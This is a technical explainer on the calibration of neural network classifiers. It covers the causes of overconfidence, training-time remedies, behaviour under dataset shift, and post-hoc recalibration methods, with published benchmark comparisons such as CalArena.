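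| Logits | Confidence | Log loss on training examples | Log loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.72 |

Training rewards each doubling, although the loss on new cases doubles overall. The predicted class never changes, so neither does the error rate.

In a real network, the error rate can even improve while the log loss gets worse. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut its learning rate tenfold at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Test error and test log loss both dropped immediately. The log loss then rose again, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was still learning to classify images better, but it was overfitting in its probabilities rather than its decisions.

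This account also fits the other experiments. A bigger network can fit all its training examples more easily, after which training can lower the loss only by raising confidence. Weight decay penalises the large weights that produce large logits. It is less clear why batch normalisation should matter, and Guo and colleagues say that its effect on the final predictions is difficult to determine.

### Newer vision models

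If size and accuracy had caused the overconfidence, calibration should have kept getting worse as models grew larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021). Two of the most accurate families, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, were also among the best calibrated. Neither relies on the convolutions used in a ResNet. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another, while MLP-Mixer is built from simple fully connected layers.

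The newer families kept their advantage after temperature scaling, which corrects overall over- or underconfidence by dividing all of a model's logits by one fitted number. Within most families, the larger models still had a somewhat higher ECE, but they were also more accurate. Changing a ResNet's size could not make it as well calibrated as a vision transformer of equal accuracy.

More pretraining data didn't explain the difference either. Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. (They call this a 300-fold increase in data, though it is closer to 230-fold.) After temperature scaling, a small ResNet had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, and a larger one had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. Longer pretraining made models more accurate and slightly worse calibrated. They suspect that the difference comes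 from architecture, but they inferred this by elimination, after examining size and pretraining, and the families also differed in other ways.

Comparisons this fine are near the limit of what ECE can measure. Its upward bias is larger for models whose accuracy is near 50%, so the bias alone can create a trend between accuracy and calibration. For one set of ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. The ranking of model families was more robust and also held under the Brier score and log loss.

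They also asked how much such differences matter to someone who can decline to use a prediction in exchange for a fixed penalty. They compared two ResNets, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate one incurred a lower overall penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested three older designs and three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ImageNet and found that the newer models were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older model, so most of ConvNeXt's miscalibration was uniform underconfidence, which a single temperature could correct.

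Hekler and colleagues don't know the cause. They suggest it could be architecture, pretraining, or the heavy data augmentation and regularisation in recent training recipes, but separating these would take a large set of new training runs. They tested only one model per design, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of design itself. An ImageNet ranking is also a poor guide to medical images. When they fine-tuned four of the designs on X-rays, ultrasound, skin photographs and retinal scans, the ranking changed, and the convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and ResNet, were both more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers.

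### When minimising a loss gives calibration

These networks can be miscalibrated even though log loss is a proper scoring rule, because a proper scoring rule guarantees calibration only at the lowest possible loss, which no network reaches. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) asked what a network must achieve instead to be calibrated on yes-or-no outcomes.

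A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its scores can lower its expected loss. If the outcome occurs 70% of the time when the score is 0.9, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the loss. If every score matches the observed frequency, no replacement helps. A perfectly calibrated model can still be far from the best possible predictor, because this criterion covers only changes to the scores, not better use of the inputs.

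Real networks are only approximately calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version. They allow only gentle adjustments: a score f becomes f + η(f), where η changes by no more than f does. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, which is a different quantity from the SmoothECE described earlier:

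smCE = max over η of E[(y − f) η(f)]

Here η must be gentle in the same sense and stay between −1 and 1. The smooth calibration error is large if some gentle function of the score predicts the direction of the model's errors. The result is

smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smCE

Both halves follow from expanding the squared loss. Suppose E[(y − f) η(f)] = β for some η. Adding βη(f) to the score changes the expected squared loss by −2β² + β²E[η(f)²]. Since |η| ≤ 1, the loss falls by at least β². If an adjusted score falls outside [0, 1], moving it to the nearest endpoint lowers the loss further. Conversely, adding η(f) to the score lowers the loss by 2E[(y − f) η(f)] − E[η(f)²], which is at most 2 × smCE.

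For the hundred predictions from the previous section, the best adjustment removes the calibration error and so lowers the Brier score by 0.0068. The bounds then put the smooth calibration error between 0.0034 and 0.082, and its actual value is 0.07. Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar result for log loss, in which the adjustment applies to the logit.

Logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum of the inputs through a sigmoid, can fail this test even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, "no" cases are spread evenly between −3 and 1 on a line, and equally many "yes" cases are spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true chance of "yes" is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A sigmoid can't form these steps. The best-fitting one predicts a chance of about 0.67 at position 0.5, where the true chance is 0.5, and about 0.86 at position 1.25, where "yes" is certain. Flattening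 the middle scores and stretching the outer ones would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't do this.

A deep network can learn to make any gentle adjustment to its own predictions, because a few extra layers can compute it. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a network should therefore be calibrated if it is trained until no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They prove this for training that minimises squared loss plus a penalty on complexity, provided that an adjustment adds only a little complexity. *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) extends the theory to training with an L₂ penalty. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that increasing weight decay improved calibration.

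Calibration depends on the loss on new cases, but training lowers the loss on the training examples. The networks of 2017 could fit a small training set perfectly, so the two losses diverged. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that newer models are better calibrated because they train on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal. This is a heuristic, not part of the proof, and the results on pretraining data offer it little support. Those results don't refute it either, because all the ResNets in that comparison were fine-tuned on the same ImageNet images, and temperature scaling had already removed the uniform overconfidence that overfitting tends to produce.

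Adjusting a single temperature cut ConvNeXt's ECE by a factor of six, so according to the theory, the model can't have been close to a minimum of plain log loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Training with altered labels or images would have this effect, because it optimizes a different objective.

### Changing the labels or the loss

Label smoothing alters the labels. With C classes and a smoothing strength λ, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, the target for each example becomes

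new target = (1 − λ) × old target + λ/C

With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the true class has a target of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The loss is now lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and widening the gap beyond that raises the loss.

Focal loss keeps the labels and multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the true class:

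focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

Here p is the probability given to the true class. With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 when p is 0.5 and 0.001 when p is 0.9, so examples for which the network already gives the true class a high probability have almost no influence. One popular version uses γ = 5 when p is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise.

Label smoothing and focal loss add no noticeable computing time, but neither loss is proper, and a network that minimised either one perfectly would be underconfident. For a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.9, the forecast that minimises the loss is 0.86 under label smoothing with λ = 0.1 and about 0.65 under focal loss with γ = 3. Both methods use this bias towards caution to counter the overconfidence that training produces, but the two may not cancel.

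Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, measured test log loss for networks trained with each loss, before and after temperature scaling. Some of their results are:

| Task and network | Ordinary log loss | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-50 | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.182 → 0.181 |
| CIFAR-100 images, WideResNet | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 0.768 → 0.768 |
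| Tiny-ImageNet images, ResNet-50 | 1.470 → 1.442 | 1.482 → 1.456 | 1.496 → 1.495 |
| Forest cover type, tabular | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.277 → 0.259 | 0.365 → 0.293 |
| Newsgroup posts, text | 0.813 → 0.731 | 0.641 → 0.636 | 0.785 → 0.707 |

When temperature scaling followed training, label smoothing had worse log loss than ordinary training in seven of the nine settings on image, tabular and newsgroup data. Focal loss did better than ordinary training in five, with a clear gain on CIFAR-100 and a clear loss on the tabular data. Log loss combines calibration with refinement, so these comparisons don't isolate calibration. On the CIFAR tasks, Horowitz and Gal report that the ECEs of all their training methods ranged from 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points before temperature scaling and from 0.5 to 1.1 afterwards. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number after training, can provide most of the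 calibration gain of a special loss.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) evaluated 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, retinal photographs and wildlife images. They also found that no special loss consistently beat ordinary log loss after recalibration. They advise skipping these methods if recalibration is possible. When it isn't, they recommend label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which adds a small penalty for predictions that concentrate on few classes. Without recalibration, this combination had the lowest ECE on shifted inputs in seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Either method alone was less reliable, and calibration on ordinary inputs often got worse.

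Mixup alters the images as well as the labels. It pairs training examples at random and blends them:

new input = m × input A + (1 − m) × input B

new target = m × target A + (1 − m) × target B

Mixup draws a new random blending weight m between 0 and 1 for each blend. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, which trains the network to give intermediate probabilities. The blending takes very little computation. Horowitz and Gal cite a 2019 study by Thulasidasan and others as evidence that mixup improves calibration, but they left mixup out of their comparison. Blended examples are more ambiguous than real photographs, so a network that matches its targets on blends may be underconfident on ordinary images.

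Horowitz and Gal's method penalises a network for giving different predictions to examples that it represents similarly. For each example, it finds the ten nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation and penalises divergence between their predicted probabilities. This added less than 1% to training time on CIFAR. Log loss was lower than with ordinary training in all eleven settings they tested, by 4 to 12% on images but by about 1% or less on tabular data and text. The advantage persisted after temperature scaling, which suggests that the penalty improves more than the overall level of confidence. However, Horowitz and Gal ran these tests themselves, and the method needs a well-chosen starting epoch and penalty strength for each task.

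### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble averages the probability vectors of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose one network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while another gives "cat" 0.3 and "dog" 0.7. Their average confidence is 0.8, but the ensemble gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4.

An ensemble that averages its members' predicted probabilities is never more confident than its members are on average, because the highest probability in the averaged vector can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. The ensemble is also usually more accurate. Lower confidence and higher accuracy both help calibration when the members are overconfident. If the members are already calibrated or underconfident, averaging can leave the ensemble underconfident, which may be why studies disagree about ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues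 cite two papers in which calibrated members didn't guarantee a calibrated ensemble or in which the ensemble was no better calibrated than its members. Minderer and colleagues cite work from 2021 on how combining ensembles with data augmentation can harm calibration.

Averaging several networks takes several times as much computing as using one, for both training and prediction. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) used ten networks for most of its tests. Increasing the number to 50 still helped on CIFAR-10, a ten-class version of CIFAR-100, but five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration on moderately or heavily distorted images, so the gain came from averaging and not just from more parameters.

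### Choosing when to stop

Developers often save a network after each epoch and keep the version with the lowest log loss on validation data. In the CIFAR-100 run that Guo and colleagues followed, this would have meant keeping the network with a 29% error rate and discarding the later one with 27%. Validation loss had started to rise because the network's confidence was growing too fast, even though it was getting better at telling the classes apart.

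*Rethinking Early Stopping* proposes dealing with the two problems separately. The choice of epoch should depend only on refinement error, which recalibration can't reduce. Calibration error can wait until training is over, when recalibration can remove much of it. The procedure has four steps:

1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation data.
2. Record the validation log loss with that temperature applied, as an estimate of the refinement error.
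3. Keep the network from the epoch where this figure is lowest.
4. Apply the fitted temperature to that network.

The estimate is imperfect because a single temperature can't remove every kind of miscalibration. A more flexible adjustment would in principle give a better estimate, but it could overfit the validation data, especially when fitted after every epoch.

The experiments used a ResNet-18, trained ten times on each of three image datasets for 300 epochs per run. Temperature scaling was applied to every final network, so only the choice of epoch differed. On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered test log loss from 1.015 to 0.983 and ECE from 0.019 to 0.016, with accuracy almost unchanged at 73%. On CIFAR-10, log loss fell from 0.161 to 0.154 and accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. On photographs of house numbers, the difference in log loss, 0.120 against 0.119, was within the noise. A larger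 network showed the same pattern.

Fitting one number after each epoch takes little compute, and the researchers wrote a fast routine for it. Stopping at the lowest Brier score requires no such fit. It did equally well on CIFAR-10 but brought almost no gain on CIFAR-100, where log loss was 1.014. On tabular data, the advantage became clear only at about 10,000 examples, with 1,600 of them used for validation. With fewer examples, the estimate was too noisy to show which rule was better.

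### When the inputs change

All these methods are designed for new cases that resemble the training data. In practice, cameras blur, hospitals replace scanners and the weather changes. A network is usually less accurate on these shifted inputs, and it stays calibrated only if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy does.

Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 kinds of image distortion, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as distortion increased. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, gave a low ECE under mild distortion and a much higher one under severe distortion. It was still better than no correction, but it tended to do worse than ensembles and dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. Ensembles performed best under distortion on both datasets. On rotated and shifted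 handwritten digits, the best method was a Bayesian one that learns a distribution over weights, though it was the least accurate on clean digits.

Some inputs belong to none of the classes. When Ovadia and colleagues gave the digit networks images from a dataset that contains no digits, most methods produced highly confident predictions. Calibration error is undefined for these inputs because no answer can be right, but a user would want low confidence scores.

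Minderer and colleagues found that as images became more distorted, calibration declined more slowly for newer architectures, namely vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, than for the other families. In most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on heavily distorted ones. The best-calibrated families on ImageNet were also well calibrated on other collections of difficult images, which is more encouraging than what Ovadia and colleagues found when they compared correction methods on a fixed architecture.

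Distorting images can make an underconfident model look better calibrated. Suppose a network is right on 85% of ordinary images with an average confidence of 0.75. On blurred images its accuracy falls to 65% and its average confidence to 0.65, so the average gap disappears. If someone had first corrected its average confidence on ordinary images to 0.85, its average confidence on blurred images might be 0.75, which is 0.10 too high.

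Hekler and colleagues observed this on real models. On a fresh set of test photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of some newer models. Under the two strongest levels of distortion, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and three other, more elaborate recalibration methods also left EVA worse calibrated than it was without correction. Underconfidence is still an unreliable safeguard, because its benefit depends on the shift being about as large as the original error. When Hekler and colleagues distorted skin photographs, even the newer designs became worse calibrated as their accuracy fell.

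Artificial blur and noise may not represent the changes that occur in practice, so Roschewitz and colleagues tested networks on real ones, such as new scanners, hospitals and regions. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, and a further test indicated that the improvement came from pretraining, not model size. This doesn't contradict Minderer and colleagues, who found that calibration on ordinary ImageNet images changed little with the amount of pretraining data.

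For a single network, the most effective remedy was to include some irrelevant images when fitting the recalibration function. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like textures. With the extra images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. However, calibration on ordinary inputs sometimes became considerably worse, so the method may not suit someone who expects little shift.

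The texture images often harmed ensembles of three networks. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network and then averaging their predictions worked best for these ensembles. Averaging first and scaling afterwards gave better calibration on ordinary inputs but worse calibration on shifted ones, probably because averaging calibrated networks leaves the ensemble slightly underconfident, which offsets part of the overconfidence caused by the shift. Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models had the best calibration overall.

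All of these methods can fail under severe shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested pretrained satellite-image classifiers on images with artificial cloud added. Under heavy cloud, one model had an ECE of 0.400. Temperature scaling left it almost unchanged, at 0.403, because the temperature was fitted only on images without added cloud. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can become less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

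## Recalibrating a trained network

Recalibration passes a trained network's scores through a function fitted on held-out labelled cases. The function needs only the network's outputs, so it works even on a model whose weights are secret. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside labelled cases that resemble the ones the network will handle in use.
2. Choose a family of recalibration functions.
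3. Fit the function to those cases by minimising a proper loss, usually log loss.
4. Check the recalibrated scores on fresh labelled cases.
5. Refit the function when the inputs change.

Holding out data for recalibration leaves less for training. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, recalibrated on 5,000 and tested on 10,000. People with less data can use cross-validation. For example, they can split the data into eight parts, train eight models that each leave out a different part, and pool each model's predictions on the part it left out. This uses all the data for both training and recalibration, but requires eight training runs.

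A recalibrated network needs to be checked on cases outside the calibration set, because a flexible recalibration function can overfit that set. When the data change, refitting the function requires new labels, but skipping this step risks leaving the network miscalibrated. In the satellite example from the previous section, a temperature fitted on clear images did not improve calibration on images under heavy cloud.

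### Functions for a yes-or-no event

The simplest recalibration functions take one score, p, for one event. Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. For the hundred predictions in the section on measurement, where the event is "the prediction was right", it changes 0.95 to 0.84 and 0.75 to 0.70, and leaves 0.55 unchanged.

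Isotonic regression fits the bin boundaries to the data. It finds the non-decreasing function m that minimises Σ(y_i − m(p_i))². Suppose five cases have scores p_i of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and outcomes y_i of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second outcome is higher than the third, so isotonic regression pools those two cases and gives both their average outcome. The new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are risky, because one later case with the opposite outcome makes the log loss infinite.

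Two variants soften these steps. Centred isotonic regression places each average at the mean score of its group and joins the points with straight lines, so in the example a score of 0.4 becomes 0.40 instead of 0.5. Venn–Abers calibration fits isotonic regression twice for every new case, once with the case added as a "no" and once as a "yes". If the two fits give p₀ and p₁, the final score is p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). For example, if p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.7, the final score is about 0.64. When data are so scarce that the fits give 0 and 1, the formula returns 0.5.

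Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for support vector machines, fits a curve with two numbers, a and b, to the logit z:

q = σ(az + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid. For the hundred predictions, the best fit is a = 0.51 and b = 0.19, which changes the three scores to 0.84, 0.68 and 0.57. These differ slightly from the observed frequencies, but chance affects two fitted numbers less than it affects a separate frequency for every bin. Some software, including the library scikit-learn, applies the same formula to the probability p instead of the logit. In that version, no choice of a and b leaves the scores unchanged, so it can damage a model that was already calibrated.

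Beta calibration treats the two ends of the scale separately:

q = σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c)

With a = b it is Platt scaling on the logit. With different values, it can correct high scores more than low ones.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, add a squared term:

q = σ(γz² + az + b)

They derive it from a simple model in which the logits of "yes" cases and of "no" cases each follow a bell curve, with variances s₁² and s₀². By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "yes" are then the difference between two quadratic functions of z, and the coefficient of z² is

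γ = 1/(2s₀²) − 1/(2s₁²)

This is zero only if the two curves are equally wide. Platt scaling therefore assumes equal widths in this model, but ordinary training does not guarantee them.

Spline calibration fits a smooth curve S with no prescribed formula by minimising the loss plus a penalty on bending, λ∫S″(p)² dp. A large λ keeps the curve nearly straight, and a small one lets it follow the data more closely.

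### Temperature, vector and matrix scaling

With K classes, temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, T, before the softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

For logits of 4, 2 and 0 at T = 1, the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1. They add up to 62.99, so the top probability is 54.60 / 62.99 = 0.867. At T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and their exponentials (7.39, 2.72 and 1) add up to 11.11. The top probability falls to 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665.

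| T | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The ranking of the classes is the same in every row, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. The previous section used these logits for a group of new cases that belonged to the three classes 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. For that group, T = 2 corrects all three probabilities.

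Developers choose the T that minimises log loss on the calibration cases. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that this is an easy problem. Written in terms of β = 1/T, the loss is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Its slope is

(actual log loss − log loss implied by the model's own probabilities) / β

At T = 1, the actual loss for the example is 0.99. If the labels followed the model's probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the loss would be 0.44. The slope is therefore positive, so lowering β, which raises the temperature, reduces the loss. At T = 2 both losses are 0.83, so the slope is zero and the loss is at its minimum. A computer can find this point by repeatedly halving a range of values for β. Guo and colleagues' method took about ten iterations and a fraction of a second.

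Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used β to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated.

One can also set T so that average confidence equals accuracy. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, compared this rule with log loss on eight image classifiers. Log loss gave temperatures from 1.07 to 2.14, all above 1, as expected for overconfident networks. For VGG19 on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with log loss and to 4.8% with the matching rule. The two rules gave similar results on the other seven classifiers. Clarté and colleagues also constructed an artificial problem in which matching was clearly better.

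Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and intercept, and matrix scaling lets every logit influence every class:

vector scaling: q = softmax(a₁z₁ + b₁, …, a_K z_K + b_K)

matrix scaling: q = softmax(Wz + b)

W is a K-by-K table of weights, where K is the number of classes. With 100 classes, temperature scaling fits one number, vector scaling fits 200, and matrix scaling fits 10,100. As Silva Filho and colleagues point out, matrix scaling amounts to adding another fully connected layer to the network and can overfit in the same way.

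### The comparison that made temperature scaling popular

Guo and colleagues tested these methods on image and text classifiers in 2017. Some of their results, as ECE in percent with 15 bins, are:

| Data and network | None | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
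| 200 bird species, ResNet-50 | 9.19 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 1.85 | 3.00 | 21.13 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 6.28 | 4.52 | 5.18 | 1.99 | 2.24 | – |
| 20 newsgroup topics, averaging network | 8.02 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, cut the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Vector scaling fits a multiplier for each class, and the multipliers came out nearly equal, so most of the calibration error in these networks was overconfidence shared evenly across classes. Matrix scaling worked well with ten classes but made calibration worse with a hundred or more. On CIFAR-100, it fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images and raised the ResNet's classification error from 27.8% to 38.8%. It failed to converge on ImageNet.

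Temperature scaling became the standard method after this study. But the comparison relied mainly on ECE, covered networks that shared one kind of error, and tested a form of matrix scaling that researchers later improved.

### CalArena

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) carried out a much larger comparison in *CalArena*, with nearly 2,000 experiments (1,791 by the counts they list) that each pair a dataset with a trained model. They fitted every recalibration method to the model's validation predictions and judged it on the test predictions. The models range from logistic regression and boosted trees to large pretrained models for tables and recent vision transformers.

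Their criterion is post-hoc improvement, the amount by which recalibration lowers a proper score on test data:

improvement = Brier score before − Brier score after

A function of the scores can't add information about the cases, so it can't lower the refinement error. Any improvement must come from better calibration, and any information the function destroys reduces that improvement. For example, the constant score of 0.74 from the section on measurement has an ECE of zero but an improvement of −0.006.

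The researchers combined the experiments using win rates. A method's win rate is the share of competitors it beats in each experiment, averaged over the experiments in a benchmark. The competitors include the unrecalibrated model.

| Benchmark | Experiments | Leading methods | Best win rate | Largest average Brier improvement by any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, classical models, 2 classes | 832 | Spline, quadratic, beta | About 0.6 | 0.0036 |
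| Tables, advanced models, 2 classes | 314 | Spline, quadratic, beta | Above 0.7 | 0.0025 |
| Images, 2 classes | 13 | Platt on logits | Above 0.8 | 0.0348 |
| Tables, classical models, 3 or more classes | 520 | Structured matrix, structured vector | Close to 0.7 | 0.0065 |
| Tables, advanced models, 3 or more classes | 84 | Spline, structured matrix, vector | Three nearly tied | 0.0003 |
| Images, many classes | 20 | Structured matrix, structured vector, vector | Close to 0.95 | 0.0517 |
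| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 8 | Ensemble temperature, structured vector, temperature | Almost 1.0 | 0.0042 |

Quadratic scaling ranked first on average across the three two-class benchmarks, followed by Platt scaling on the logits, beta calibration and splines. Across the three benchmarks with more classes, excluding ImageNet, the order was structured matrix scaling, structured vector scaling, ordinary vector scaling and splines. The structured methods are regularised versions of matrix and vector scaling. Ensemble temperature scaling ranked first on ImageNet, but not on every measure, as structured vector scaling lowered log loss by 0.041 compared with its 0.026. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with an equal probability for every class.

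The need for recalibration varied far more across benchmarks than the ranking of methods did. On the image benchmarks other than ImageNet, the unrecalibrated model had a win rate below 0.2, so almost any sensible method helped. With classical models on two-class tabular data, the unrecalibrated model won about half its comparisons. On both two-class tabular benchmarks, every method's 95% interval for the average Brier improvement includes zero.

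The researchers invented quadratic scaling and both structured methods, and they chose the default penalties for the structured ones using about half of the classical many-class tables. That gives structured matrix scaling some advantage on that benchmark. It doesn't explain the larger lead on images, which weren't used to set the penalties. The researchers also ran every method at fixed settings, so methods that benefit from tuning may rank higher when tuned.

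Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) offer a partly independent check in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, where they applied five recalibration methods to 21 classifiers on tabular datasets with two classes. Beta calibration lowered log loss in 67% of cases and Venn–Abers in 63%, with average reductions of about 14% for each. Platt scaling lowered it in only half. Three of the strongest classifiers, TabICL, CatBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine, seldom benefited. In this study, recalibration left fewer examples for training, so some of the harm may come from weaker base models rather than the recalibration functions.

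Venn–Abers did worse in CalArena, where it barely improved on the unrecalibrated tabular models. The choice of measure probably explains part of the difference. On CalArena's classical two-class tables, Venn–Abers ranked fourth of 20 for average log loss but ninth for average Brier score, and it avoids the extreme probabilities that log loss penalizes most.

### Why binning looks better than it is

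In CalArena, methods that bin the scores often rank high on ECE but low on the other metrics. The table compares histogram binning (ten bins with equal numbers of cases) with the smoother methods. Negative changes in ECE and the Brier score are improvements.

| Benchmark | Method | Change in ECE | Change in Brier score | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, classical, 2 classes | Histogram binning | −0.024 | +0.004 | −0.6 |
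| | Quadratic | −0.009 | −0.004 | 0.0 |
| Images, many classes | Histogram binning | −0.067 | +0.051 | −10.9 |
| | Structured matrix | −0.089 | −0.052 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet | Histogram binning | −0.028 | +0.651 | −73.7 |
| | Structured vector | −0.032 | −0.003 | 0.0 |

On the two-class tables, histogram binning had the best ECE of all 20 competitors and the worst Brier score. Binned scores take only a few values, so each non-empty bin in the ECE calculation tends to hold many cases. This keeps chance gaps between accuracy and confidence small, which reduces the upward bias of ECE. A smooth method spreads its scores over more bins, which makes its ECE look worse.

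Binning can also remove distinctions that the network had made. Suppose a wide bin merges the predictions scored 0.95 and 0.75 in the running example. Of those 80 cases, 63 were right, so all of them now get 0.79. The scores are calibrated on these cases and ECE is zero. But the Brier score is 0.1834, compared with 0.1797 for separate bins, because the merged bin gives the same score to a group that was right 84% of the time and a group that was right 70% of the time.

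The damage is much greater with many classes, where histogram binning handles each class separately and rescales the results to sum to one. On ImageNet, goldfish make up about 0.1% of the images, while the top bin for the goldfish class holds 10% of all images. Even if that bin contains every goldfish, only 1% of its images are goldfish. A photograph with a goldfish probability of 0.95 therefore drops to 0.01 at most, the same value as thousands of images that only looked a little orange. An average image also falls into the top bin for about 100 classes, so the network's clear first choice no longer stands out among them. This accounts for the loss of 74 points of accuracy.

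In earlier experiments by Guo and colleagues, histogram binning reduced the ECE of a DenseNet trained on ImageNet from 6.28% to 4.52% but raised its error rate from 22.6% to 48.3%.

Isotonic regression is less crude because it adds a step only where the data require one, but it still assigns the same probability to every score within a step. Centred isotonic regression, which replaces the steps with sloping lines, had a higher win rate than the standard version in CalArena.

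### Matrix scaling with penalties

Overfitting made the networks overconfident, and plain matrix scaling also overfits, on a smaller scale. When Berta and colleagues fitted it to a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, test log loss rose by 35.4, whereas temperature scaling lowered it by 0.602.

Structured matrix scaling has the same number of parameters but makes each departure from temperature scaling costly. It first applies a fitted temperature, which also puts the logits of different networks on a common scale, so that the same penalty has a similar effect on all of them. It then fits

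q = softmax((I + D + M)z + b)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves the logits alone. D adjusts each class's own multiplier, M holds the influences of each class on the others, and b holds the intercepts. If D, M and b are all zero, the method is plain temperature scaling. With M alone at zero, it becomes vector scaling. The fit minimises

log loss + λ_b (K^ρ / n^τ) ‖b‖² + λ_D (K^ρ / n^τ) ‖D‖² + λ_M ((K(K − 1))^ρ / n^τ) ‖M‖²

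where n is the number of calibration cases. The penalties grow with the number of parameters in each group and shrink as data accumulate. To see the effect, set the exponents and the λ weights to 1. With 10 classes and 5,000 cases, the factor on M is 90/5,000 = 0.018. With 100 classes it is 9,900/5,000 = 1.98, more than a hundred times as large, so the method stays close to vector scaling unless the evidence for a link between two classes is strong. Ten times as many cases would bring the factor back down to about 0.2.

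Dirichlet calibration, an earlier regularised version of matrix scaling, also penalises large weights, but its penalty on M weakens as the number of classes grows. On the same ResNet, Dirichlet calibration raised log loss by 0.400, while structured matrix scaling lowered it by 0.608.

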